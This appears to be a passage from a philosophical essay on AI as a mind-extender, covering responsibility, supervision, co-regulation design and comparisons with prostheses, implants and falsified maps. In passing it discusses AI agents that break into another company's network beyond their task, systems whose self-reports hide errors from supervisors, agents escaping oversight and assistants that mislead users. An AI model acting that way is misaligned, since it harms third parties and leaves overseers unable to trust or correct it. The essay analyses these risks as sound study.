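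A further difficulty is deciding who the responsible individual is. *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds* (2020) contrasts the view that a person's surroundings partly make up her mental states with the view that we should explain and evaluate the behaviour of individuals. These views conflict if "individual" means the human organism. A supporter of the extended mind could say that the individual is Janet together with her system. But Janet and the software need different remedies, because a reprimand that may make Janet more careful won't change the software.

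Courts may not need to decide where Janet's mind ends. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never been just a description of someone's mental state. Courts infer it, attribute it and sometimes treat a fiction as fact in order to allocate blame and manage risk. On this account, a court could perhaps treat the discrimination as the firm's intentional act without finding a biased mind. But it could also put all the blame on Janet, so it would need some other reason to choose between her and the firm.

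### What a person needs to be answerable

Whether it is fair to blame Janet depends partly on her abilities, and an extender can change those. Telakivi and colleagues adapt three conditions for being a moral agent, someone we can properly hold responsible. A moral agent must be able to choose freely, be able to deliberate about what she ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and be both motivated and able to act on that deliberation. People can have these abilities to different degrees, and in some situations but not others. Telakivi and colleagues use six imaginary people to show how an extender could strengthen or weaken each ability.

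| Condition | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Mari has a severe personality disorder and can't control her impulses. A smart shirt helps her to do so | Reko's assistant plans his days and suggests his replies until he no longer feels in charge |
| Moral deliberation | Riku can't tell when he has upset someone. A smart helmet recognises emotions from faces and voices | Jari's memory device shows him events that never happened, and he bases moral decisions on them |
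| Motivation and action | Lisa has depression and can't bring herself to do what she knows is right. A device tracks her moods and releases chemicals that help her act | Sari buys a device that prompts her to do the right thing, then loses her own motivation to do it |

Most of these devices don't exist yet, although Telakivi and colleagues say that much of the necessary technology does.

In the first three cases, the extender makes people responsible in situations where they weren't before. Spectacles do the same for a short-sighted driver. Once he has them, we can blame him for failing to see a pedestrian or for leaving his spectacles at home. By the same reasoning, Riku might be at fault for taking off his helmet before a difficult conversation.

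A device can also change how much praise its user deserves. Ilari, a young athlete with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, sometimes bullies his teammates during anxiety attacks, and his coach praises him when he manages to stay calm. His behaviour improves after he gets a smartwatch that warns him of an attack and suggests ways to calm down. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether he now deserves less credit, because staying calm takes less effort. They conclude that the watch lets him express his full moral agency, and that he no longer needs extraordinary effort to meet ordinary duties. He may deserve less praise for effort, but his teammates have more reason to trust him.

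The last three cases are harder to judge. Telakivi and colleagues count Mari's shirt as part of what makes her a moral agent, but they describe Reko as a moral agent whom technology prevents from acting as one. They justify the difference by separating what belongs to a person's thinking from what belongs to the person as an agent. They suggest determining the second by finding the abilities that make someone a moral agent and counting those as the person's own.

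This risks implying that an extender is part of its user when it helps but foreign when it harms. Reko could then never be to blame for what his assistant led him to do. We don't reason this way about a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car but is to blame for drinking before he drove. Telakivi and colleagues partly answer this by saying that judgement depends on whether the person chose the device and knew the risks. They add that such devices become harder to refuse as more of ordinary life requires them, and harder to give up once habit or atrophy sets in. So it makes sense to ask what Reko knew while he could still easily have stopped. Janet may never have had that chance if her employer chose the system for her.

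Sari's case is the least convincing of the six. We don't usually excuse people for having stopped caring about doing right, and we often blame them for it. She may deserve some sympathy if she couldn't have foreseen the effect, but that depends on what she knew, as it did with Reko.

### Intentions that form with a program's help

Mari and Lisa know what they want, and their devices help them do it. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) describe cases in which a program contributes to an intention while it is still forming. Their opening example uses a colleague instead of a program. Someone at a conference is saying that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is too something, but can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it. The word expresses what the speaker thinks, although someone else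 supplied it.

The term "midtended cognition" describes cognition that lies between what a person intends from within and what extends her thinking from outside. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of her intentional creation of a product and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over that product.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe such cases along two dimensions. Depth is how finely the contributions of person and system alternate. Someone who asks for an image and receives a finished one is having something like a conversation, whereas midtention involves smaller contributions, such as single words or strokes of a drawing. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written. If Anna's software completed each line as she drew it, in the style of her earlier buildings, the process would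 be deep and wide.

They compare this to a potter whose clay anticipates her hand movements and starts to shape itself. Ordinary clay affects what a potter makes, but it has no record of her earlier pots. They also mention a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve the shot. The player feels only smooth play, even though the racket produces part of the stroke. So a tool that extends the body can also contribute to an action without its user noticing.

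Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo don't think the AI is an agent. Its output has the structure of human purposes because people with purposes produced its training material. A stop sign also serves a purpose without understanding English, but unlike a generative system, it can't produce new signs. If they are right, the person using the AI is the only agent involved, but part of what she makes comes from a process she doesn't direct.

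X's sense of authorship is a weak test of who deserves credit, as they partly acknowledge in saying that it doesn't guarantee an authentic product. A person may adopt a suggestion because it is the word she was about to use, or what she would have found with more research. But she may also adopt it out of trust, laziness, or fear that her own standards are lower than the machine's. She could feel like the author in all of these cases.

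Where a suggestion came from usually matters less for blame. The speaker at the conference has to defend the remark about Deleuze, whoever supplied the word. The case is harder when many small suggestions add up. Anna might accept 200 completed lines, each of them sensible, and end up with a building she would have rejected if she had seen it whole at the start. If a window supplier had paid for some of the suggestions, she might not notice that either. She didn't choose the building at any single moment. She is still responsible for the whole, mostly because she can look at the finished drawing before she sends it.

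### When an extender becomes another agent

Hernández-Orallo and Vold require that an extender lack autonomy. Under that requirement, extenders would not raise one of the best-known worries about AI, the control problem, which is the risk that a system will pursue goals other than those people intended. A system that does nothing on its own can't do that, so the control problem would arise when people delegate to AI rather than when they use it as an extender.

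Some cases fit this division well. Suppose a firm sets several AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own network overnight, and they break into another company's computers. The firm delegated a task to the agents, and they carried it out separately instead of extending any one person's thinking.

An everyday assistant fits it less well. The woman going to the clinic asks her assistant which bus to take, then decides for herself whether to get on. A month later, she might ask the same assistant to book her next appointment, pay for it and tell her employer she will be away. The assistant extends her planning the first time and acts on her behalf the second, though her phone may look the same both times.

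The two uses lie on a scale, because a system can take more or fewer steps before its user has a chance to step in. If each step has an independent probability e of departing from what she wants, the chance that at least one of n steps does so is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate e is 1 per cent per step, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent over ten steps and 63 per cent over 100. Real steps aren't independent, since a system may correct an early mistake or build on it. An error rate she can tolerate in answers she reads one at a time may still be too high for a long task she hands over. She is also likely to judge the assistant by its record with buses, where she found out about mistakes, and then trust it with messages she never sees.

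So Hernández-Orallo and Vold's distinction applies better to uses than to products. They recommend that developers distinguish between autonomous systems and tightly coupled ones, but a developer whose product is both can't draw that distinction once, at the design stage. The assistant could instead ask for permission each time before acting outside the conversation. That would mark the change of role and make the woman's part in the result clearer. But if it asked fifty times a day, she would probably start approving the requests without reading them.

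An extender probably doesn't have to lack autonomy, either. Hernández-Orallo and Vold themselves allow that a parent can extend a child, and parents are autonomous. A guide dog is an example involving the body. Trainers teach it to disobey a command that would lead its owner into traffic, so it is safer than a perfectly obedient extension of the kind Brey described. Even if the owner and the dog are collaborating, it would be strange to deny that the dog also extends what the owner can perceive and do. If a resource can be both an extender and an agent, calling something an extender doesn't show that it is free of the control problem.

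### Supervisors who think with what they supervise

Firms and governments often respond to the risks of delegation by requiring a human supervisor. This works best if the supervisor can judge the system's results independently. A supervisor who relies on the system's own account of its work may miss errors the account leaves out.

Let m be the share of cases the system gets right, h the share of its errors that its own account hides, and d the share of the remaining errors that the supervisor catches. The share of cases in which an error gets past her is

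(1 − m)[h + (1 − h)(1 − d)].

If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and she catches 80 per cent of its errors without using its account, then on average two errors in every 100 cases get past her. If she works from the system's account and six of the ten errors don't show in it, the average rises to 6.8, even though she still catches 80 per cent of the other four.

That makes her a weaker check than an equally skilled supervisor who works independently, but not necessarily weaker than one with no help. Someone who has to review a thousand pages a day unaided might catch only a fifth of the errors, which would let eight in 100 through. It would be better to give her a different tool that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the system she is checking.

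Evidence from recruitment, Janet's own field, suggests that human oversight helps somewhat. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored how fairly recruiters' selections represented men and women (higher is fairer). The AI recommendations alone scored 0.699 at most. Human oversight raised this to 0.791, still below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched manually without them. The highest scores came from manual searches by recruiters who had already worked with the recommendations.

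This last result seems to count against the view that contact with a biased system always worsens people's judgement. Seeing a one-sided list may have prompted some recruiters to look for the people missing from it. But recruiters who skip recommendations may differ from those who use them, or may be filling different jobs, which could explain some of the gap. The scores also cover only gender, so a recruiter could improve on them while missing some other bias.

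A human supervisor can protect a firm more than she protects anyone else. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that software licences usually make the user responsible. They expect this to encourage firms to employ extended humans wherever rules forbid a fully autonomous system or require a human in the loop. They ask who is responsible for a mistake when a doctor uses a diagnosis system, compared with when a system diagnoses patients by itself. They also warn that people could be used as extended "zombies" to get around a ban, such as one on autonomous weapons.

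The number of decisions a supervisor must make is a fair indication of whether she is there for this reason. If Janet's firm expects her to approve 300 applications in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She can't read them properly in that time, let alone notice a pattern of discrimination. It also matters whether she can see what the program left out and whether the firm penalises her for overruling it. If she has neither the time nor the authority to change the result, the firm should bear most of the blame, even though she signed every rejection.

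### Designing one thinking system

A recent proposal holds that this approach to safety starts in the wrong place. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that we can't make AI safe by treating it as an external thing to constrain. They want designers to treat a person and an AI system as one thinking system whose parts keep each other in check, which they call cognitive co-regulation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

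1. AI increasingly influences what people notice, which options they consider and when they decide, often before they have consciously thought about it.
2. Supervision from outside assumes that the supervisor's judgement stays sound enough to correct the system.
3. If the system has changed how she thinks, that assumption fails, and the fault lies in the combination of person and system.
4. So safety has to come from the design of the combination.

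The first premise draws on a theory by Chiriatti and colleagues, who call this early influence System 0 because it comes before both fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Janet's software might show her 20 of 500 applicants. She could judge those 20 carefully and never find out that the program had dropped better candidates. Gutoreva and colleagues concede that the theory has not yet been directly confirmed empirically, but this kind of filtering is familiar from search engines and can be explained without a new theory of the mind.

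In Gutoreva and colleagues' design, people keep responsibility for goals, values and judgement, while AI contributes pattern recognition and rapid calculation. The system should show its sources where possible, show how uncertain it is, make it easy to compare sources, and prompt the user to check when a lot is at stake. They think people lose skills and judgement mainly when delegating without any such structure.

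The proposal has much in its favour. A cane is safe for much the same reason, because its user corrects each movement by what he feels, which no outside inspector could do for him. The programmers who learned from their assistant had the same software as those who didn't, so how they worked with it may have mattered more than any limit on the software itself. And a supervisor can't correct for an influence on her judgement that she doesn't know about.

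Gutoreva and colleagues answer three objections, including that AI systems can't regulate anything together with a person because they have no goals or intentions. The researchers reply that co-regulation concerns how each side affects the other, whatever the system is like inside. The reply is fair, since a thermostat helps regulate a room's temperature without intending to.

Another is that researchers on automation already have remedies, such as choosing the right degree of automation and encouraging the right amount of trust. Gutoreva and colleagues reply that these remedies fail when the tool changes the thinking that the supervisor needs to supervise it. They add that AI agents working through long tasks can escape supervision before anyone can recover it. But in their limitations section, they say that their claims, developed mainly for conversational AI, may not apply to long-running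 agents. They are therefore least sure of their alternative for the same systems they use to show that supervision fails.

Critics could say that real coordination requires both sides to share goals and adapt at a similar pace. Gutoreva and colleagues answer that people often coordinate well with unequal contributions. A surgeon and a nurse do, but both want the patient to live, and each can tell the other to stop. A company may design its software for aims that the person using it doesn't share.

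It is also unclear how anyone would test the proposal, which Gutoreva and colleagues say nobody has directly validated. They suggest measuring how closely a person and a system are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, which is the amount that one set of decisions reveals about the other:

I(H; A) = Σ p(h, a) log₂ [p(h, a) / (p(h) p(a))].

Here p(h, a) is the share of cases in which the person decides h and the system decides a, and p(h) and p(a) are the shares in which each decision occurs overall. If Janet's program accepts half of the applicants and she always agrees with it, the result is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if she always does the opposite of what the program recommends, or if she and the program agree because both are always right. If her decisions have no connection with the program's, the result is 0. The measure can therefore show that two sets of decisions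 are connected, but not whether the connection is safe.

The conclusion that safety can't come from outside seems too strong. The design rules that Gutoreva and colleagues recommend are constraints, and a company that profits from quick, confident answers may not adopt them unless someone forces it to. An outside auditor could also examine the 480 applications that Janet never saw, which is more than she could do by changing her own habits. When a person hands over a whole task and goes home, there is no shared thinking to design, so limits on what the system can do have to protect everyone until she comes back.

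A person and a program can work well together and still treat other people badly. Janet and her software might work quickly, correct each other's slips and favour the same candidates, yet both underrate women who have taken time off to raise children. A woman they reject has no part in their co-regulation, so she still needs someone outside it to complain to.

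## Whether thinking or the machinery makes the difference

Janet's software differs from a cane in two ways. Like an AI assistant, it extends thinking rather than the body, and it is a networked program rather than a stick. If it is more worrying than a cane, either difference could be the reason.

A powered prosthetic hand and a printed map help to separate the effect of extending thinking from the effect of the machinery. The prosthesis extends the body, but it may run software that decides part of each movement. The map extends thinking, since people plan routes with it, but it is only paper. If the concerns come from extending thinking, only the map should raise them, and if they come from the machinery, only the prosthesis should.

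Brey holds that people can embody a calculator or a computer as well as a cane, because a practised user perceives and handles numbers through the device. A tool for thinking can therefore be as transparent in use as a tool for moving, so how a device feels to use is not enough to distinguish the two.

### Prosthetic hands that help with the grip

In shared control, a person and an automated system jointly control a machine. According to *A Review of Myoelectric Control for Prosthetic Hand Manipulation*, the two are combined because automation is efficient at precise, repetitive work, while people adapt faster to unpredictable surroundings.

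In December 2025, the University of Utah described a hand of this kind. Its engineers fitted a commercial bionic hand with fingertips that sense pressure and nearby objects, and trained a neural network to move each finger to the right distance for a firm grasp. The wearer's own signals still help control the hand, because he may want to open it and drop something. Four people with amputations between the elbow and the wrist tried it on everyday tasks. Lead author Marshall Trout said that with the system's help they could very reliably grasp a cup and pretend to drink, but without it they crushed or dropped the cup every time (Michigan Public, 2025). Nature Asia (2025) reports that users found the tasks less mentally tiring, though it is too early to tell how well the method works over the long term.

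Earlier trials support this. EPFL's *A smart artificial hand for amputees merges user and robotic control* reports a successful test in 2019 with three amputees and seven other people. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, two people with paralysed limbs controlled a robotic arm with brain signals, and moved objects more successfully when an autonomous system helped with the grasp. These three studies are good evidence that shared control can work, but they included only nine disabled people, so they provide little evidence about its effects over ten years.

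Such a hand is designed so that its wearer doesn't have to check each adjustment of the fingers. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* explains that when something starts to slip from a natural hand, reflexes can begin to correct the grip in as little as 50 milliseconds, without any conscious decision. Prosthesis users have to watch for slips instead, and a robotic reflex could do this for them. So unchecked reliance can be a design goal for tools that extend the body too, with the natural reflex as its model, much as memory is the model for automatic endorsement. But a dropped cup is hard to miss, while a mistake in machine-aided thinking may go unnoticed.

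Responsibility is less clear. Suppose the wearer shakes hands with a child and the prosthesis squeezes too hard. He chose to shake hands, but the software contributed to the grip. Whether he felt in control will not settle who is to blame, because people can feel more or less in control than they are. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that giving a robot more autonomy improved people's performance but reduced their sense of control. It also mentions earlier participants who preferred to control the robot directly, even though they performed worse that way.

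In other experiments, people felt they had control when they had little or none. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019), two people shared one virtual body. Participants who had no control over its movements still rated their control higher when both people were aiming at the same target. In *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand* (2015), people reported feeling strong control over an artificial hand that they seemed to be moving by thought, although the brain-computer interface was fake. Predictable movement probably helps produce this feeling, as *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment* suggests. Its participants were healthy people in virtual reality who could always see where the limb was going, so a real prosthesis that moves unexpectedly might feel different.

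### A pacemaker recall and an unsupported eye

The Utah results concern a device that interprets its wearer's movements. A pacemaker does less interpreting, but its ability to communicate by radio was enough to create a security risk. On 29 August 2017, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, announced a recall of certain pacemakers in *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017). They were made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had taken over. An unauthorised person could have changed how the pacemakers worked, and about 465,000 people in the country had one. The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed.

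Under the recall, clinics could install new software in about three minutes without removing the pacemaker, which kept the heart going at 67 beats per minute during the update. In the company's earlier updates, 0.003 per cent of devices stopped working completely and 0.023 per cent lost their settings. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would disable about 14 and wipe the settings of about 107. If a complete failure and an attack were equally bad, the update would be worthwhile only if it lowered a patient's chance of an attack by more than about one in 33,000. In practice, a failure in a clinic is less dangerous than an attack at home, particularly as the FDA advised that patients who depended on their pacemakers have the update where temporary pacing was available.

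The FDA told doctors to discuss these risks with each patient. This is close to the consent to updates that Vold and Hernández-Orallo want for AI extenders, and it had the drawback that Clowes and colleagues predicted. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25 per cent of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The other three-quarters kept the old software, whether by choice or not. Still, patients who can refuse a pacemaker update have more say than most people have over a chatbot update.

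In April 2018, the FDA announced an update for certain implanted defibrillators that, like the pacemaker update, also dealt with a battery fault (American Hospital Association, 2018). In *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, Menon (2026) counted 18 FDA warnings about medical devices and related systems between June 2013 and January 2025. She classed 17 of them as high severity, but the FDA had received no reports of injuries or deaths. The danger is therefore real in principle, but the evidence of actual harm is much weaker than it is for false beliefs formed with chatbots.

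A pacemaker may not be an extension on Brey's definition, because nobody uses it to carry out an intention. But a prosthetic hand with a radio link could have the same weakness, so what the recall shows about the machinery still applies.

People can also lose the use of a connected device without an intruder. More than 350 people around the world received the Argus II, an implant made by Second Sight Medical that gives some blind people a crude form of vision. The company began to phase it out in 2019 and nearly collapsed for lack of money. In February 2022, Fierce Biotech reported that upgrades and repairs were no longer available and that the company planned to merge with a maker of drug implants.

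IEEE Spectrum's investigation, in a passage reproduced by Science Friday, describes how Barbara Campbell's Argus II implant shut down after four years of use. She was about to go down some stairs in a New York subway station when she heard three beeps and the patches of light and dark disappeared. Any device can break, but an Argus II user whose implant fails now has nowhere to get it repaired.

Sandberg, writing on Oxford's practical ethics blog, compares this with the "bricking" of household robots and other smart products, which stop working once their makers stop supporting them. The comparison fits the business side of the case very well, but it leaves out that getting rid of an implant, unlike a robot, takes surgery. In this respect, withdrawing support for a bodily device may be worse than withdrawing GPT-4o was.

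An eye implant is a slightly awkward example of extending the body rather than thinking, because McLuhan and Rothenberg would have grouped the senses with thought. Nobody would group a pacemaker with thought. Together, the two devices show that outside interference and dependence on a company can both arise without an extension of thinking.

### Fifty years of false maps

Maps aid thinking without being machines, so they can help show whether thinking or the machinery makes the difference. In 1988 Viktor Yashchenko, the head of the Soviet mapping agency, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the country had falsified nearly all its public maps for about fifty years, on the orders of the secret police. Mapmakers had moved roads and rivers, tilted city districts and put streets in the wrong places. They did this to mislead foreign enemies, but foreign governments had satellites by then, and the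 people who got lost were mostly Soviet tourists.

The state was able to mislead a whole population with printed maps, which don't adapt to their users or connect to anything. So interference on a large scale doesn't require computers, provided that one organisation controls the supply. The errors were also hard to find without visiting the place, which helped the state. A walker who reached a river would discover that a bridge on the map didn't exist, but she couldn't have known this while planning the route at home. A second map wouldn't have revealed the error if the same agency had altered both.

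The agency still had much less power than the provider of an AI assistant. It couldn't alter the maps it had already sold, just as a dishonest maker of canes couldn't alter canes already sold, and a single good surveyor could expose a false road for everyone who had bought the map.

### Four cases side by side

The table gives a rough judgement of how each concern applies to each object in ordinary use. In the table, the prosthesis has shared control and the assistant runs on a company's computers.

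| Concern | Cane | Powered prosthesis | Printed map | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked trust | Low. The next step exposes most errors | Moderate. The wearer cannot follow each adjustment, but sees a dropped cup | Moderate. A false road looks like a real one until someone goes there | High. A wrong answer looks normal, and the user may never test it |
| Interference | Someone has to get hold of it | The maker can end support, and outsiders may get in if it is connected | The publisher can falsify it, but only before printing | The provider or an intruder can read it or change it at any time, for one user or for all |
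| Loss of ability | Low. The user still does the sensing | Unknown. The wearer may get less practice at controlling the grip | Low to moderate. The reader still plans the route | Moderate to high. The user may stop planning, or never learn how |
| Unclear responsibility | Low | High when software helps to make the movement | Low. A publisher answers for the map and a reader for using it | High when the answer influences a decision |

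Interference and unclear responsibility depend mostly on the machinery. Both are worse with the prosthesis than with the cane, although each extends the body, and both are worse with the assistant than with the map, although each extends thinking. The Soviet maps are an exception for interference, but the danger came from the publisher's monopoly rather than from people thinking with the maps, and a state monopoly on canes could have led to bad canes in the same way.

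"Machinery" covers several features that need not occur together. Sharing control with a machine makes responsibility unclear, a network connection gives outsiders a way to gain access, and dependence on a provider leaves the user at risk of losing the service. A pocket calculator is a machine for thinking, but it has none of these features and raises hardly any concerns beyond a decline in mental arithmetic.

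The concern about unchecked trust is tied more closely to thinking than to machinery. People take longer to notice errors in a map than in a cane, even though both are passive, and longer to notice them in an assistant than in a prosthetic hand. Machinery makes the problem worse, because an assistant keeps producing new answers and the user has no past experience with most of them. So the concern seems to depend on both thinking and machinery.

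Neither the thinking nor the machinery explains loss of ability very well, because GPT Base and GPT Tutor were alike in both respects but affected learning very differently. The loss seems to depend more on what the user still has to do. The prosthesis is a particularly poor test, because an amputee has already lost the natural grip that the device partly replaces, and the trials were too short to detect a decline in skill.

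Concerns about interference and responsibility therefore depend mostly on the machinery and not on the thinking, but this isn't true of how long errors stay hidden. The comparison covers four selected objects, and other choices would change some of the entries. For instance, a navigation app with its maps stored on the phone would fall somewhere between the map and the assistant.

### Harm that hides itself

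A machine that extends thinking might cause a more troubling problem than hidden errors by weakening the abilities a person needs to notice that it is harming her and decide to stop using it. A faulty cane leaves these abilities intact, so a man who trips over it is as able as before to recognize that the cane is at fault and replace it.

Some evidence fits this contrast. The University of Utah reports that nearly half of all users give up their prosthetic arms, often because they find the controls poor and tiring to use. Claude's users, by contrast, gave higher ratings than average to conversations in which they seemed to have taken on false beliefs. But the two findings measure different things, and people who are unhappy with a chatbot also stop using it.

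A simple model shows why such harm would matter. Suppose that each day a person has a probability p of noticing an error. If p stays the same, she is certain to notice eventually. But suppose the error also reduces her chance of noticing by a fraction k each day. The probability that she never notices is then

(1 − p) × (1 − p(1 − k)) × (1 − p(1 − k)²) × …, or roughly e^(−p/k).

If her chance of finding the error starts at 5 per cent a day and shrinks by 5 per cent each day, there is about a 36 per cent chance that she never finds it. If it shrinks by 10 per cent each day, that rises to about 60 per cent. A fairly slow decline in judgement can therefore mean that she never finds an error she would otherwise have found within weeks.

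The model doesn't show that only extensions of thinking do this, and distorted senses can have a similar effect. People who lose their hearing gradually often think that everyone else has started to mumble, and the volunteers whose rod had a foam half could not work around the fault by touch. But other senses usually remain intact, so a man whose faulty glasses make a doorframe look bent can run his hand down it to check.

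Drugs are a better comparison. Alcohol makes people worse at driving and also worse at judging whether they are fit to drive. Addiction can keep people from stopping even when they notice the harm, as with the many smokers who know what cigarettes do to them. Drugs can therefore weaken a person's judgement even though they aren't extenders.

Even if drugs are irrelevant because they aren't tools, the same concern applies to insulin pumps, which are. In June 2019, according to Menon, the FDA warned that an unauthorised person could change the settings of certain pumps and cause dangerously low blood sugar. No update could fix the problem, so the warning led to the recall of 11 models. Low blood sugar can make people confused, and a confused person may not realise that the pump is at fault or manage to switch it off. The pump does part of the pancreas's work, and nobody uses it to think. A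 device for the body can therefore also impair its user's ability to detect the harm it causes, which is enough to show that the concern isn't new in kind.

The harms still differ in how easily other people notice them. Someone with low blood sugar may slur her words or stumble, and a friend who knows about the pump can help. Someone with a false belief usually reasons and talks as well as ever, so her friends may not notice anything wrong unless the subject comes up.

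Propaganda has this feature too, and works through beliefs as an AI assistant does. A government that persuades its citizens that all foreign broadcasts are lies has taught them to reject whatever might correct them, without extending anyone's mind. But propaganda usually tells millions of people the same thing, which they can compare with empty shop shelves and what their neighbours have seen, while an assistant can tell each user a different story.

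Bad advisers are the closest parallel to the assistant. A dishonest financial adviser can persuade an elderly client that her children are after her money, so that their warnings seem to prove him right. He knows her well, adapts what he tells her and has aims of his own. This kind of manipulation is not new, and Brey's hired expert could have done the same to the landlord. The harm in such cases is clearly cognitive, but it comes from relying on another person's judgement, whether or not that person extends one's own thinking.

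Through an AI assistant, one company can advise millions of people at once, and the assistant may have more information about each of them than a human adviser would. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagine an extender that learns which words or intonation a person often uses just before she makes a compelling argument, and suggests them when she needs one. Someone who knew that much about how she reasons would also have a good idea of how to persuade her.

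She may also use the same assistant to remember what she was told, compare it with other sources and decide whether she is relying on the assistant too much. A client can complain about her adviser to someone else. If the woman asks her assistant whether it has been sending her the long way round, she is like the Soviet hiker who buys a second map from the same agency. The concern here is greater in degree, and how much greater depends on how much of her checking she does through the one device.

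This suggests a precaution that doesn't depend on her noticing anything. People who plan to drink sometimes give a friend their car keys beforehand, while they can still judge sensibly. She could likewise arrange for a friend to check some of the assistant's answers with her from time to time against other sources. She would have to choose the friend without asking the assistant. In the model, if she has even a 1 per cent chance each day of discovering the error, and the error cannot reduce that chance, she is certain to discover it eventually. With that chance alone, discovery takes 100 days on average.
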